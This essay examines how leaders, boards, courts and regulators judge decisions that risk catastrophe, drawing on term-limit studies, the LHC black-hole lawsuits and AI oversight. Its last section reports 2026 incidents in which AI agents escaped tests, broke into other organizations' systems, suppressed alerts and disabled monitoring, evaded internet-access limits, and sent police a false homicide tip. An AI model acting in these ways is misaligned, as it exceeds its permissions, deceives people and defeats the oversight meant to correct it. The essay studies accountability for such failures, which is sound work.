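Suppose a leader must choose between two versions of a project, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The safer version fails mildly the rest of the time. The more dangerous one fails mildly 15 per cent of the time and kills everyone 5 per cent of the time. If the public gives her 10 points for a success and takes away 10 for a mild failure, her expected scores are

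safer: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 = 6

more dangerous: 0.80 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 6.5

The dangerous version is better for the leader's reputation because some of the failures people would have blamed her for now kill those people instead. Most leaders would still choose the safer version to stay alive, but concern for their reputation would give them a reason to choose the dangerous one.

The public could correct this by punishing leaders for taking the risk, whatever the outcome. It would be able to do so in 95 per cent of cases, so a penalty of a little more than half a point for choosing the dangerous version would be enough. But people would usually have to condemn someone whose gamble had just succeeded, and Baron and Hershey's students found that difficult even when only one patient's life was at stake.

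They would also have to know the odds, which a clean record wouldn't reveal. If a developer has taken five gambles, each with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, anyone who examines its record will find five successes, just as they would if there had been no danger. A surgeon's record is more informative because it includes her failures. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors may infer from their survival.

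### Boards, investors and courts

A board can dismiss a chief executive at any time, so in one way she faces a more constant threat than a governor does. But the governors and mayors answered to the people their conduct harmed. The equivalent finding for an executive would be that she steals less from shareholders, and we could infer little from it about how careful she is with everyone else. If investors reward speed, a stronger threat of dismissal could make her less careful.

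Boards don't seem much better than voters at separating judgement from luck. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan examined 3,365 chief executive departures between 1993 and 2009. Boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive when her whole industry was doing badly, which she was unlikely to have caused. A fall from very good to very poor industry performance doubled the chance of dismissal.

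Preparedness probably earns leaders as little credit in a company as in government. Directors can read a safety budget more easily than voters can, but they can't see the accident it prevented, and they know exactly how much revenue the company lost by delaying a product.

American courts try to avoid outcome bias. Under the business judgment rule, they generally protect directors who made an informed decision in good faith, even if it ended badly. This is fair to directors, but together with insurance it means they rarely pay anything themselves. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies paid out of their own pockets.

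There is better evidence that liability changes what companies do. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, so Pat Akey and Ian Appel could compare plants whose parents gained protection with plants whose parents didn't. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), they report that the protection raised toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent. The plants were investing less in pollution control and weren't producing more.

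Judson Boomhower studied the opposite kind of change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Texas began requiring oil and gas companies to post bonds or buy equivalent cover, which made it harder for them to avoid paying for environmental damage by going bankrupt. Environmental outcomes improved substantially among small companies, partly because some of those with the worst records left the business.

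These two studies are probably the most relevant to AI developers, because they concern harm to outsiders and penalties that a court or regulator can actually collect. They support the assumption behind Weil's damages for near misses, that companies take more care when they expect to pay. But leaks and emissions are common enough for officials to count, so neither study shows how a company would treat a danger that had never caused harm.

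### Findings that would change minds

If better studies found that last-term leaders behave no worse than those who can run again, even where voters can see what leaders do, people who think power is legitimate only if others can remove its holders would have to give up the incentive argument. They could keep the argument about domination, which doesn't depend on how anyone behaves.

The view that majorities may not bind later majorities depends less on this evidence, but it assumes that losers accept a decision partly because they may later reverse it. That assumption would look doubtful if outvoted minorities accepted permanent decisions as readily as temporary ones.

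Alt and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the benefit in the second column of results for the governors came from choosing good people and how much came from experience. This is the most important unknown for defenders of selection, because if experience explains nearly all of the benefit, selection offers little protection in a decision that nobody has made before. Alt and colleagues suggest studying governors whom a court unexpectedly allowed to run again, since these governors would have gained experience without expecting another election.

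Supporters of earlier penalties should worry most about companies that respond to liability by hiding accidents or moving dangerous work into subsidiaries with few assets. If companies usually responded this way, larger damages would make the public less safe.

None of the term-limit studies measured whether leaders who can't run again neglect precautions against rare disasters more than other leaders do. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that the difference may be small, because voters give even leaders who can run again little reason to prepare. If so, term limits would remove little deterrence against this kind of neglect.

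## Whether anyone can judge such a decision before its outcome

If a decision might leave no court or electorate to judge it afterwards, somebody has to judge it in advance. Public hearings, trials for reckless endangerment and compulsory insurance all depend on a person or body that can assess the danger before anyone knows the result. Judges have already faced this problem, when several people asked courts to stop a particle accelerator because they feared it would destroy the Earth.

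### A machine that might swallow the Earth

CERN, the European organization for nuclear research, built the Large Hadron Collider to collide protons at almost the speed of light and study the particles that come out. Opponents feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would stay inside the Earth and slowly consume it. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts the dispute in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) and asks how a judge should decide it.

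Physicists gave three different reasons in nine years for dismissing the danger. In 1999, a group assessing an American collider wrote that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. Two years later, theorists calculated that the LHC might make one every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. A 2003 study for CERN accepted this, but said the black holes would evaporate at once through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 and nobody had observed. William Unruh, who had helped establish Hawking's theory, co-wrote a 2004 paper that called it an open question whether real black holes evaporate. Unruh later said that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very "weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

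In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore assumed the worst, that the black holes would last, and worked out what would follow:

1. A new black hole would be so much smaller than an atom that it would grow only when it happened to run into a particle. In a universe with seven dimensions, it would need at least six billion years to threaten the Earth, by which time the Sun will probably have engulfed the planet anyway. With five dimensions, it might need only 300,000 years, which they thought too short to be reassuring.
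2. Particles from space, called cosmic rays, have been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. But a black hole made this way might fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might stay.
3. Some stars are dense enough to stop a black hole made by cosmic rays. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would no longer exist. Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs, the dense remnants of burnt-out stars, with the right mass, age and magnetic field. All eight are still there.

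They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe. The American Physical Society's particle physics division and Britain's Institute of Physics both endorsed CERN's safety report. Johnson himself thinks a disaster is very unlikely.

The few scientists who disagreed mostly worked in other fields. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that the Earth might last little more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. Two journals rejected his paper. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued more cautiously that the white dwarfs didn't rule out smaller black holes, which might pass through them. He proposed raising the collider's energy in small steps. Giddings and Mangano replied to another of his arguments within three weeks, but according to Johnson they never answered the one about white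 dwarfs.

Johnson is more critical of how CERN presented the conclusion than of the physics. Giddings and Mangano had found no *significant* risk. CERN's assessment group, which relied on their work, wrote that there was "no conceivable danger", and the committee that reviewed the group's report said that the report excluded "any possibility" of danger. Everyone who wrote the two main documents also had some connection with CERN. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* describes the reviewing committee as a group of external scientists, but that committee also advises CERN's governing council on its research.

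### Switching it on to find out

In August 2008, a few weeks before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was due to start, the CERN physicist John Ellis showed colleagues a slide saying that "The Best Answer" to critics of its safety was to "get the LHC working". He said people would know within weeks that the safety report had been right.

Johnson objects that an uneventful start would prove nothing about a black hole that took years to grow, and Giddings and Mangano had described growth on that timescale. An uneventful start would rule out a black hole that destroyed the Earth within days, but people could observe this only if they had survived. It would probably still end the argument, because hardly anyone sues to stop a machine that is already running.

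An electrical fault damaged the collider that September, and it didn't run again until November 2009. The years since then count against Rössler's estimate, but they provide almost no evidence about a process lasting 300,000 years. The white dwarfs remain much better evidence of safety than the collider's record.

An AI developer could give a version of Ellis's answer, saying that critics will see how safe a system is once people are using it. Release would show that a system was unsafe if it failed immediately, but would show very little about the safety of one that behaved well for years while people gave it more and more control.

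### What the courts decided

One opponent sued CERN in Switzerland in 2008, but the court dismissed the case because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. Other opponents sued governments that supported the project.

Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii, arguing that the United States had helped to build the collider without the environmental review that American law requires. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed their suit in September 2008. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (Cuniberti, 2008) explains that the law covers only a "major federal action", and she found none. She didn't need to decide whether the feared injury was too hypothetical for a lawsuit, but an appeals court ruled on this in 2010. According to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010), it held that a "speculative fear of future harm"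 doesn't give anyone the right to sue, and that the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to a missing American review, since the United States doesn't control CERN.

The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to halt the launch and gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court still had to consider whether the experiment violated the right to life.

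German judges came closest to discussing the danger itself. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to use its membership of CERN to keep the collider's energy at the level of older machines. After two lower courts refused her an emergency order, she went to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). It rejected her complaint as inadmissible, but added that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act to protect people. If a scientific project might cause harm of "apocalyptic" extent, that harm must be ruled out for practical purposes on current scientific knowledge, a standard the court took from its Kalkar ruling.

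However, the court left most of the judging to the government. Ministers have to consider every defensible scientific view but needn't follow each one, and judges check only whether ministers have considered them. The court said that judges cannot decide a scientific controversy. It noted that even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while the majority considered the models refuted. If an unrefuted theory were enough to stop an experiment, the court said, research in nuclear physics would be impossible.

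The woman's ordinary lawsuit continued until October 2012, when the higher administrative court in Münster ruled against her. AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) quotes the court's finding that there was "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports". This ruling addressed the substance more directly than any other, but the judges were still assessing CERN's reports, not deciding between rival theories of black holes. By then the collider had been running for almost three years. The Constitutional Court had said in 2010 that she couldn't expect a final judgment before the collider reached the energy she feared.

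### Why the usual legal tests fail

American courts can sometimes stop a risk before it does harm. In 1946 a federal appeals court ruled for a railway that wanted to stop a coal company from removing the underground pillars that held up a mountainside beside the railway's tracks. A landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train, but the judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this rule would stop the collider, but it would also stop most modern activities, because they carry some risk to life.

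A judge deciding whether to order a temporary halt would normally use a less drastic test. In one common version, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that she would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. She can easily show the second here, since losing the Earth is worse than idling thousands of scientists. The case then depends on whether the questions are serious, which a judge may have to decide within weeks. Ellis himself suspected that even well-educated physicists from other fields might be unable to follow the paper by Giddings and Mangano.

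Judges usually turn to experts when they can't follow the science. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, they consider whether an expert's theory is testable, reviewed by other scientists, and accepted in the field. Johnson finds none of these criteria helpful in the CERN case. The only conclusive test of the critics' theory would destroy the court if the theory were true. Other scientists had examined the critics' papers online, but the judge couldn't tell whether they had found real errors. Acceptance in the field strongly favoured CERN, but the plaintiffs were challenging the field's judgement, and nearly every particle physicist had some stake in the result.

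He is right that a judge shouldn't treat a profession's verdict on itself as final, but he goes too far in saying that general acceptance means almost nothing. Physicists also had families and wanted to live. A field with thousands of members, some of whom would have become famous for finding a fatal mistake, gives better evidence than a panel with the same stake and no rivals.

Cost-benefit analysis offers no practical way around the question of whom to believe if the possible loss is treated as infinite. Under a standard formula, a precaution is justified if it costs less than P × L, the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If L is infinite, P × L is infinite for any probability above zero, so the formula would rule out any experiment with even the slightest chance of ending the world.

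Finite numbers work little better. The American judge Richard Posner tried them on an older collider on Long Island, using benefits of 2.1 billion dollars over ten years, costs of 1.7 billion, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction over the same period, and a loss of 500 trillion. In billions of dollars, the result is

2.1 − 1.7 − (0.000001 × 500,000) = −0.1

so the collider wasn't worth running. Posner admitted that he had plucked the research benefit out of the air, and he valued each life at 50,000 dollars because people will pay very little to avoid tiny risks. Johnson raises the yearly benefit from 250 to 350 million dollars and lowers the value of a life to 35,000, and the same collider shows a gain of about 1 billion. At the 5 million dollars per life that economists infer from wages in dangerous jobs, the expected loss alone is 30 billion. A judge who wanted either answer could get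 it from numbers that nobody could prove wrong.

### Examining the scientists instead of the science

Johnson proposes that judges examine what they can understand, which is how people concluded that the project was safe. He suggests looking into four possible sources of error.

The longer a theory has survived, the more a court should trust it. Physicists had twice abandoned their main argument about black holes, and the third version was new when CERN relied on it.

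Careful people make errors in calculations and leave things out of their models. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 5 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

People who have spent their careers on a project may find it hard to believe it is dangerous, and colleagues may punish anyone who voices doubts. A court could question witnesses under oath about what they thought at the time and whether they felt free to say it.

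*Conflicts of interest.* One safety study for the Long Island collider was written by four physicists, three of whom planned to do experiments there. They said that a risk of up to 1 in 5,000 of destroying the Earth, calculated on cautious assumptions, left "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems, they lowered the figure to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk was acceptable.

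To explain why such errors matter so much, Johnson uses a formula from three Oxford researchers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk *if the argument is sound*. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose experts calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times what the experts reported, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

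Signs of bias help a judge estimate only one term in the formula, P(flawed). She still needs P(disaster if flawed), which is a question about physics. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, black holes would still very probably evaporate, as Hawking predicted. Johnson sets no level of suspicion at which a judge should stop a project, and says he is agnostic about whether a judge should have stopped this one. Most ambitious research relies on new theory and involves people with careers at stake, so a strict judge could stop nearly all of it. A court would also have to examine the critics as closely as the physicists, since critics can also become attached to a conclusion.

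Still, his approach gives a court a useful task, which is to find out whether the people in charge looked for reasons to stop and would have listened if someone had found one. The court can do this even though it can't determine whether the Earth will survive.

### How the AI case differs

The comparison with AI is weakest on safety, the most important point. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, whereas many AI developers call the danger from their own technology serious, as the heads of three leading companies did in their 2023 statement on extinction. There is also no evidence about AI comparable to the white dwarfs. CERN could argue that collisions like the collider's had already happened many times in nature, but nobody has observed an advanced AI designing its own successors.

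These differences would help someone who asked a court to stop an AI project. The Constitutional Court mainly faulted the woman for relying on isolated warnings and failing to give a coherent account of the danger. It also said that if experts discuss a catastrophe as a real possibility, and others can follow their reasoning, the state must take suitable precautions, or stop taking part if it is involved. Warnings about AI come much closer to this description than hers did. A plaintiff would still have to show that the government had done nothing or that its measures were plainly inadequate, which is difficult once a country has any AI law.

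In the United States, no treaty protects an AI company from lawsuits, so plaintiffs would avoid one of the obstacles faced by those who sued CERN. The rule about speculative fear would still apply, though, and it is very poorly suited to a danger with no precedent. A plaintiff might have to wait for an injury before a court would hear the case.

The methods Johnson proposes fit AI companies better than they fit CERN. A court could ask whether managers set a launch date before seeing the test results, whether employees who objected lost their influence, and whether the company changed its standard after a system failed to meet it. The court could answer these questions from emails and testimony even if no expert could say how dangerous the system was. But courts are slow, and about four years passed between the first German application and the ruling in Münster. A developer could train several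 generations of systems in that time.

### Who can review AI in advance

Johnson points out that an injunction would have been easy to get if an agency had set binding safety standards for accelerators and CERN had broken them. The European Union now has something similar for AI. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its officials can demand a developer's documents, request access to a model's source code, and test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so. If they find a serious risk, they can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. They can fine a developer that refuses.

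This is real power, but the Commission doesn't issue licences, so a company can release a model before officials have formed a view of it. The rules mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so they might not cover one that a developer uses only internally. Taking a model off the European market also doesn't switch it off in an American data centre.

The Commission's main strength as a judge is its independence from the companies. A developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts but can't dismiss it. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds majority, but only as a whole. People outside Europe can't dismiss it, even though a bad decision would affect them too.

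Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. An auditor can use a company's records and interviews with its staff to compare what the company did with what it promised or what the law requires. Johnson wants judges to make a similar inquiry, but an audit needn't wait for a lawsuit. However, an auditor normally produces a report, and somebody else has to act on it. In financial auditing, companies also choose and pay their auditors and can replace them, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. If AI audits work the same way, companies will have considerable influence over their auditors. Some of the decisions that most need an audit may also come before the first audits are finished, because OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

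Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see such decisions earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine a model before release, watch how managers respond to a bad test result and talk to the researchers who ran the test. A court or regulator outside the company is unlikely to get better evidence.

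However, an embedded evaluator has much more evidence than power. She can warn the company's leaders and perhaps the public, but if her access rests on a voluntary promise, she has no legal right to stop the leaders, and the company can end the arrangement. She may also come to see things as her hosts do, especially if she shares their offices for years and needs their goodwill to get information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same problem with the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants, so it limits how long they can stay at one site. Those inspectors work for an agency that can order the plant to shut down. An AI evaluator with the same backing would be a much stronger check than one who depends on the company's invitation.

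OpenAI has proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the woman in the German case had to show that the collider was dangerous. If the evidence is too weak to show whether the system is safe, the project doesn't go ahead. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators there can't run a platform until a regulator has accepted its safety case.

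The regulator's power to refuse is essential. If the developer's own leaders decide whether the safety case is good enough, they are judging themselves, and the board that could dismiss them may want the product as much as they do. The proposal would therefore be far more useful if a law let an outside body reject the safety case before the company acted on it.

Even then, the reviewers have to look for reasons to say no. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed the hazards that probably caused the fire. An AI system that designs its successor would have no such record to make anyone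 complacent, but its developers may already be convinced that it is safe when they start writing its safety case.

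## What happened to decision-makers after recent AI incidents

If the people who review a project in advance get it wrong, some forum has to judge the decision afterwards. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organizations' computers several times. The damage was limited and every forum survived, so we can look at what they did.

### The incidents and who asked about them

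In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' skill at cyberattacks when agents escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) reports that Hugging Face confirmed the agents had reached five customer datasets.

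A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The BBC described the data there as non-sensitive, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*.

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and that they happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent law enforcement in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Google and Meta are defendants in a wider lawsuit over the dangers of advanced AI.

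| Event | Who had decided | Forum that demanded an account | Consequence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, which ran the test | State attorneys general, US senators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a California court | Subpoenas and a lawsuit, but no ruling or penalty |
| Access to the Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, which ran the agent | An Australian parliamentary committee and a government review | An apology and plans for a new law, but no penalty |
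| Breaches of three organizations, from April 2026, and later incidents | Anthropic, which ran the tests and models | The FTC and the Australian committee | A subpoena and public testimony, but no penalty |
| Harmful actions by AI systems, alleged in a suit against five developers including Google and Meta | Each company | A California court, at the request of nonprofit groups | No ruling |

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

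The Medicare breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but they did not discuss the breach. On 10 September the company sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox that officials checked once a day. These dates come from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relies on Guardian Australia. They don't establish that Altman himself knew about the breach when he met Marles.

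Twelve weeks passed before the government heard about the breach, and OpenAI had known about it for more than a month by then. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later explained that employees had treated it as a technical problem and wanted to talk to their technical counterparts. This is believable, but it suggests that nobody had made sure such an incident would reach a minister. Some of the delay was the government's. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

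Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. A victim that detects an intrusion can disclose it without waiting for the developer, but if a system misbehaves only inside the company that built it, there may be no outside victim to do so.

According to SGGP's account of California's complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company could judge whether the other 50 or so mattered without knowing they had happened.

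A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own report that agents working inside it were able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Answers in Sydney and Washington

OpenAI gave its most direct public answers on 6 October, when Kwon appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the breach should not have happened and that "we have work to do to rebuild trust", as quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. He also said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and will notify victims before it fully understands what happened. According to Kwon, this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion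 within 48 hours.

Des Viranna, a consultant, complained that OpenAI's commitments came "after the event and only when a parliament asked for them". The second criticism is a little unfair, because the company had notified New South Wales the week before the hearing.

One exchange, though about a small matter, showed the value of questioning a company in public, because it put an answer on the record that other people could test. Aaron Violi, the opposition's technology spokesman, asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write its email about the breach. Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. A few days later, Guardian Australia reported that the company's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the email, though people had checked the final version.

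The committee would have had more trouble checking what Anthropic told it. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards there, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar intrusions into Australian government services and found none. OpenAI had gone further in one respect by letting two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack.

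American officials have asked many questions that have not been answered in public. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026) reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to reply. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the agents' behaviour. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands from Republican and Democratic senators. None of these demands had led to a publicly reported finding by late November.

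Hawley, a Republican, may be unable to continue his inquiry in its present form because Democrats won back control of Congress in November. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, plans hearings on AI safety in the new Congress, but she is responding to a government audit in which chatbots helped testers plan terrorist attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

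The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, has stronger tools than a senator's letter. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It reportedly plans to take testimony from their top executives. The agency confirmed its inquiry but didn't say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its chairman also belongs to a White House AI task force that, in Engadget's view, seems more interested in promoting American industry than in regulating it.

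### No penalties so far

OpenAI will probably face no penalty in Australia. The agent's access to the portal broke no existing law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor.

His government nevertheless accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, to make incident reporting compulsory, and possibly to make it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by AI. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties, which should make them less likely to hide near misses. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie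 zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI only apologised for its breach, but a company responsible for a similar one could face penalties under the new law.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. On 12 November a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt development of the most advanced models at five companies. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes all three cases and says that Florida's request was still pending.

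California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Unlike the opponents of CERN's collider, he can point to an intrusion that has already happened, so a court will find it harder to dismiss the danger as speculative.

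In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. That may be a reason to investigate the other companies too, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

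The suit also has the problem of many hands. It names two OpenAI entities, the foundation and the company, and leaves room for 100 other defendants the state has not yet identified. Bonta may still name individuals, but for now the organization would pay for any decision its leaders made.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every four minutes. But courts can count violations differently. In a 2022 case against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one, a California appeals court counted individual misleading communications and upheld $302 million in penalties. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

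### Pauses that the companies chose

So far, the companies have imposed the most serious consequences on themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models with tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

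Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Companies in a race don't lightly give up weeks of training or a product launch, so these decisions are some evidence that responsible leaders can restrain themselves. But the FTC was already investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. The leaders may have paused because they were worried about the systems, because they expected trouble from regulators and customers, or both.

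A voluntary pause can weaken the case for a compulsory one. When Florida asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's development, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that the company had already stopped training its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards. OpenAI would decide when those safeguards were good enough, whereas the order Florida wanted would have required independent guardrails before the company could continue.

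### Who lost their jobs

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). No executive is publicly known to have lost their position over the attack.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and denies punishing them for raising concerns. Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the organization examining the attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR and wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property and calls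 the firings a pretext.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the evidence, and a company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. But whoever is right, other employees will probably tell the next outside investigator less if they think they could lose their jobs for talking. The researchers warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators.

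Other critics left by choice. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) summarizes his argument. Robinson thinks he should perhaps have stayed and fought for change, but he found this nearly impossible because everything was moving so fast.

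### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI had already tested the most obvious internal check, removing the person in charge. Altman told a Bloomberg interviewer in June 2023, "The board can fire me. I think that's important," and the board fired him five months later.

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its board owed its main duty to humanity, and investors could not vote the directors out. On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to take them. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at 86 billion dollars. Within five days, Altman had agreed to return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their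 seats.

One of those three, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, including about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that the previous directors had acted within their powers after a breakdown in trust. It found that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal and that his conduct had not required it. The new directors expressed full confidence in him.

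The board may have failed partly because it acted suddenly and explained little. If it had published its evidence, more employees might have supported it. Even so, its formal power to dismiss Altman was of little use once the staff and the main investor could move the company's work elsewhere. A board facing the same choice today would have more money and customers at stake. Regulators can at least issue orders that still apply when the staff object.

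### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't make its models adequately safe. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

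Anthropic justifies its new policy by citing the danger from a more reckless rival. That can be a good reason, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could have considered it then. The new policy requires the company to report publicly on risk at regular intervals and to publish a plan for safety work, so it still owes the public some explanation.

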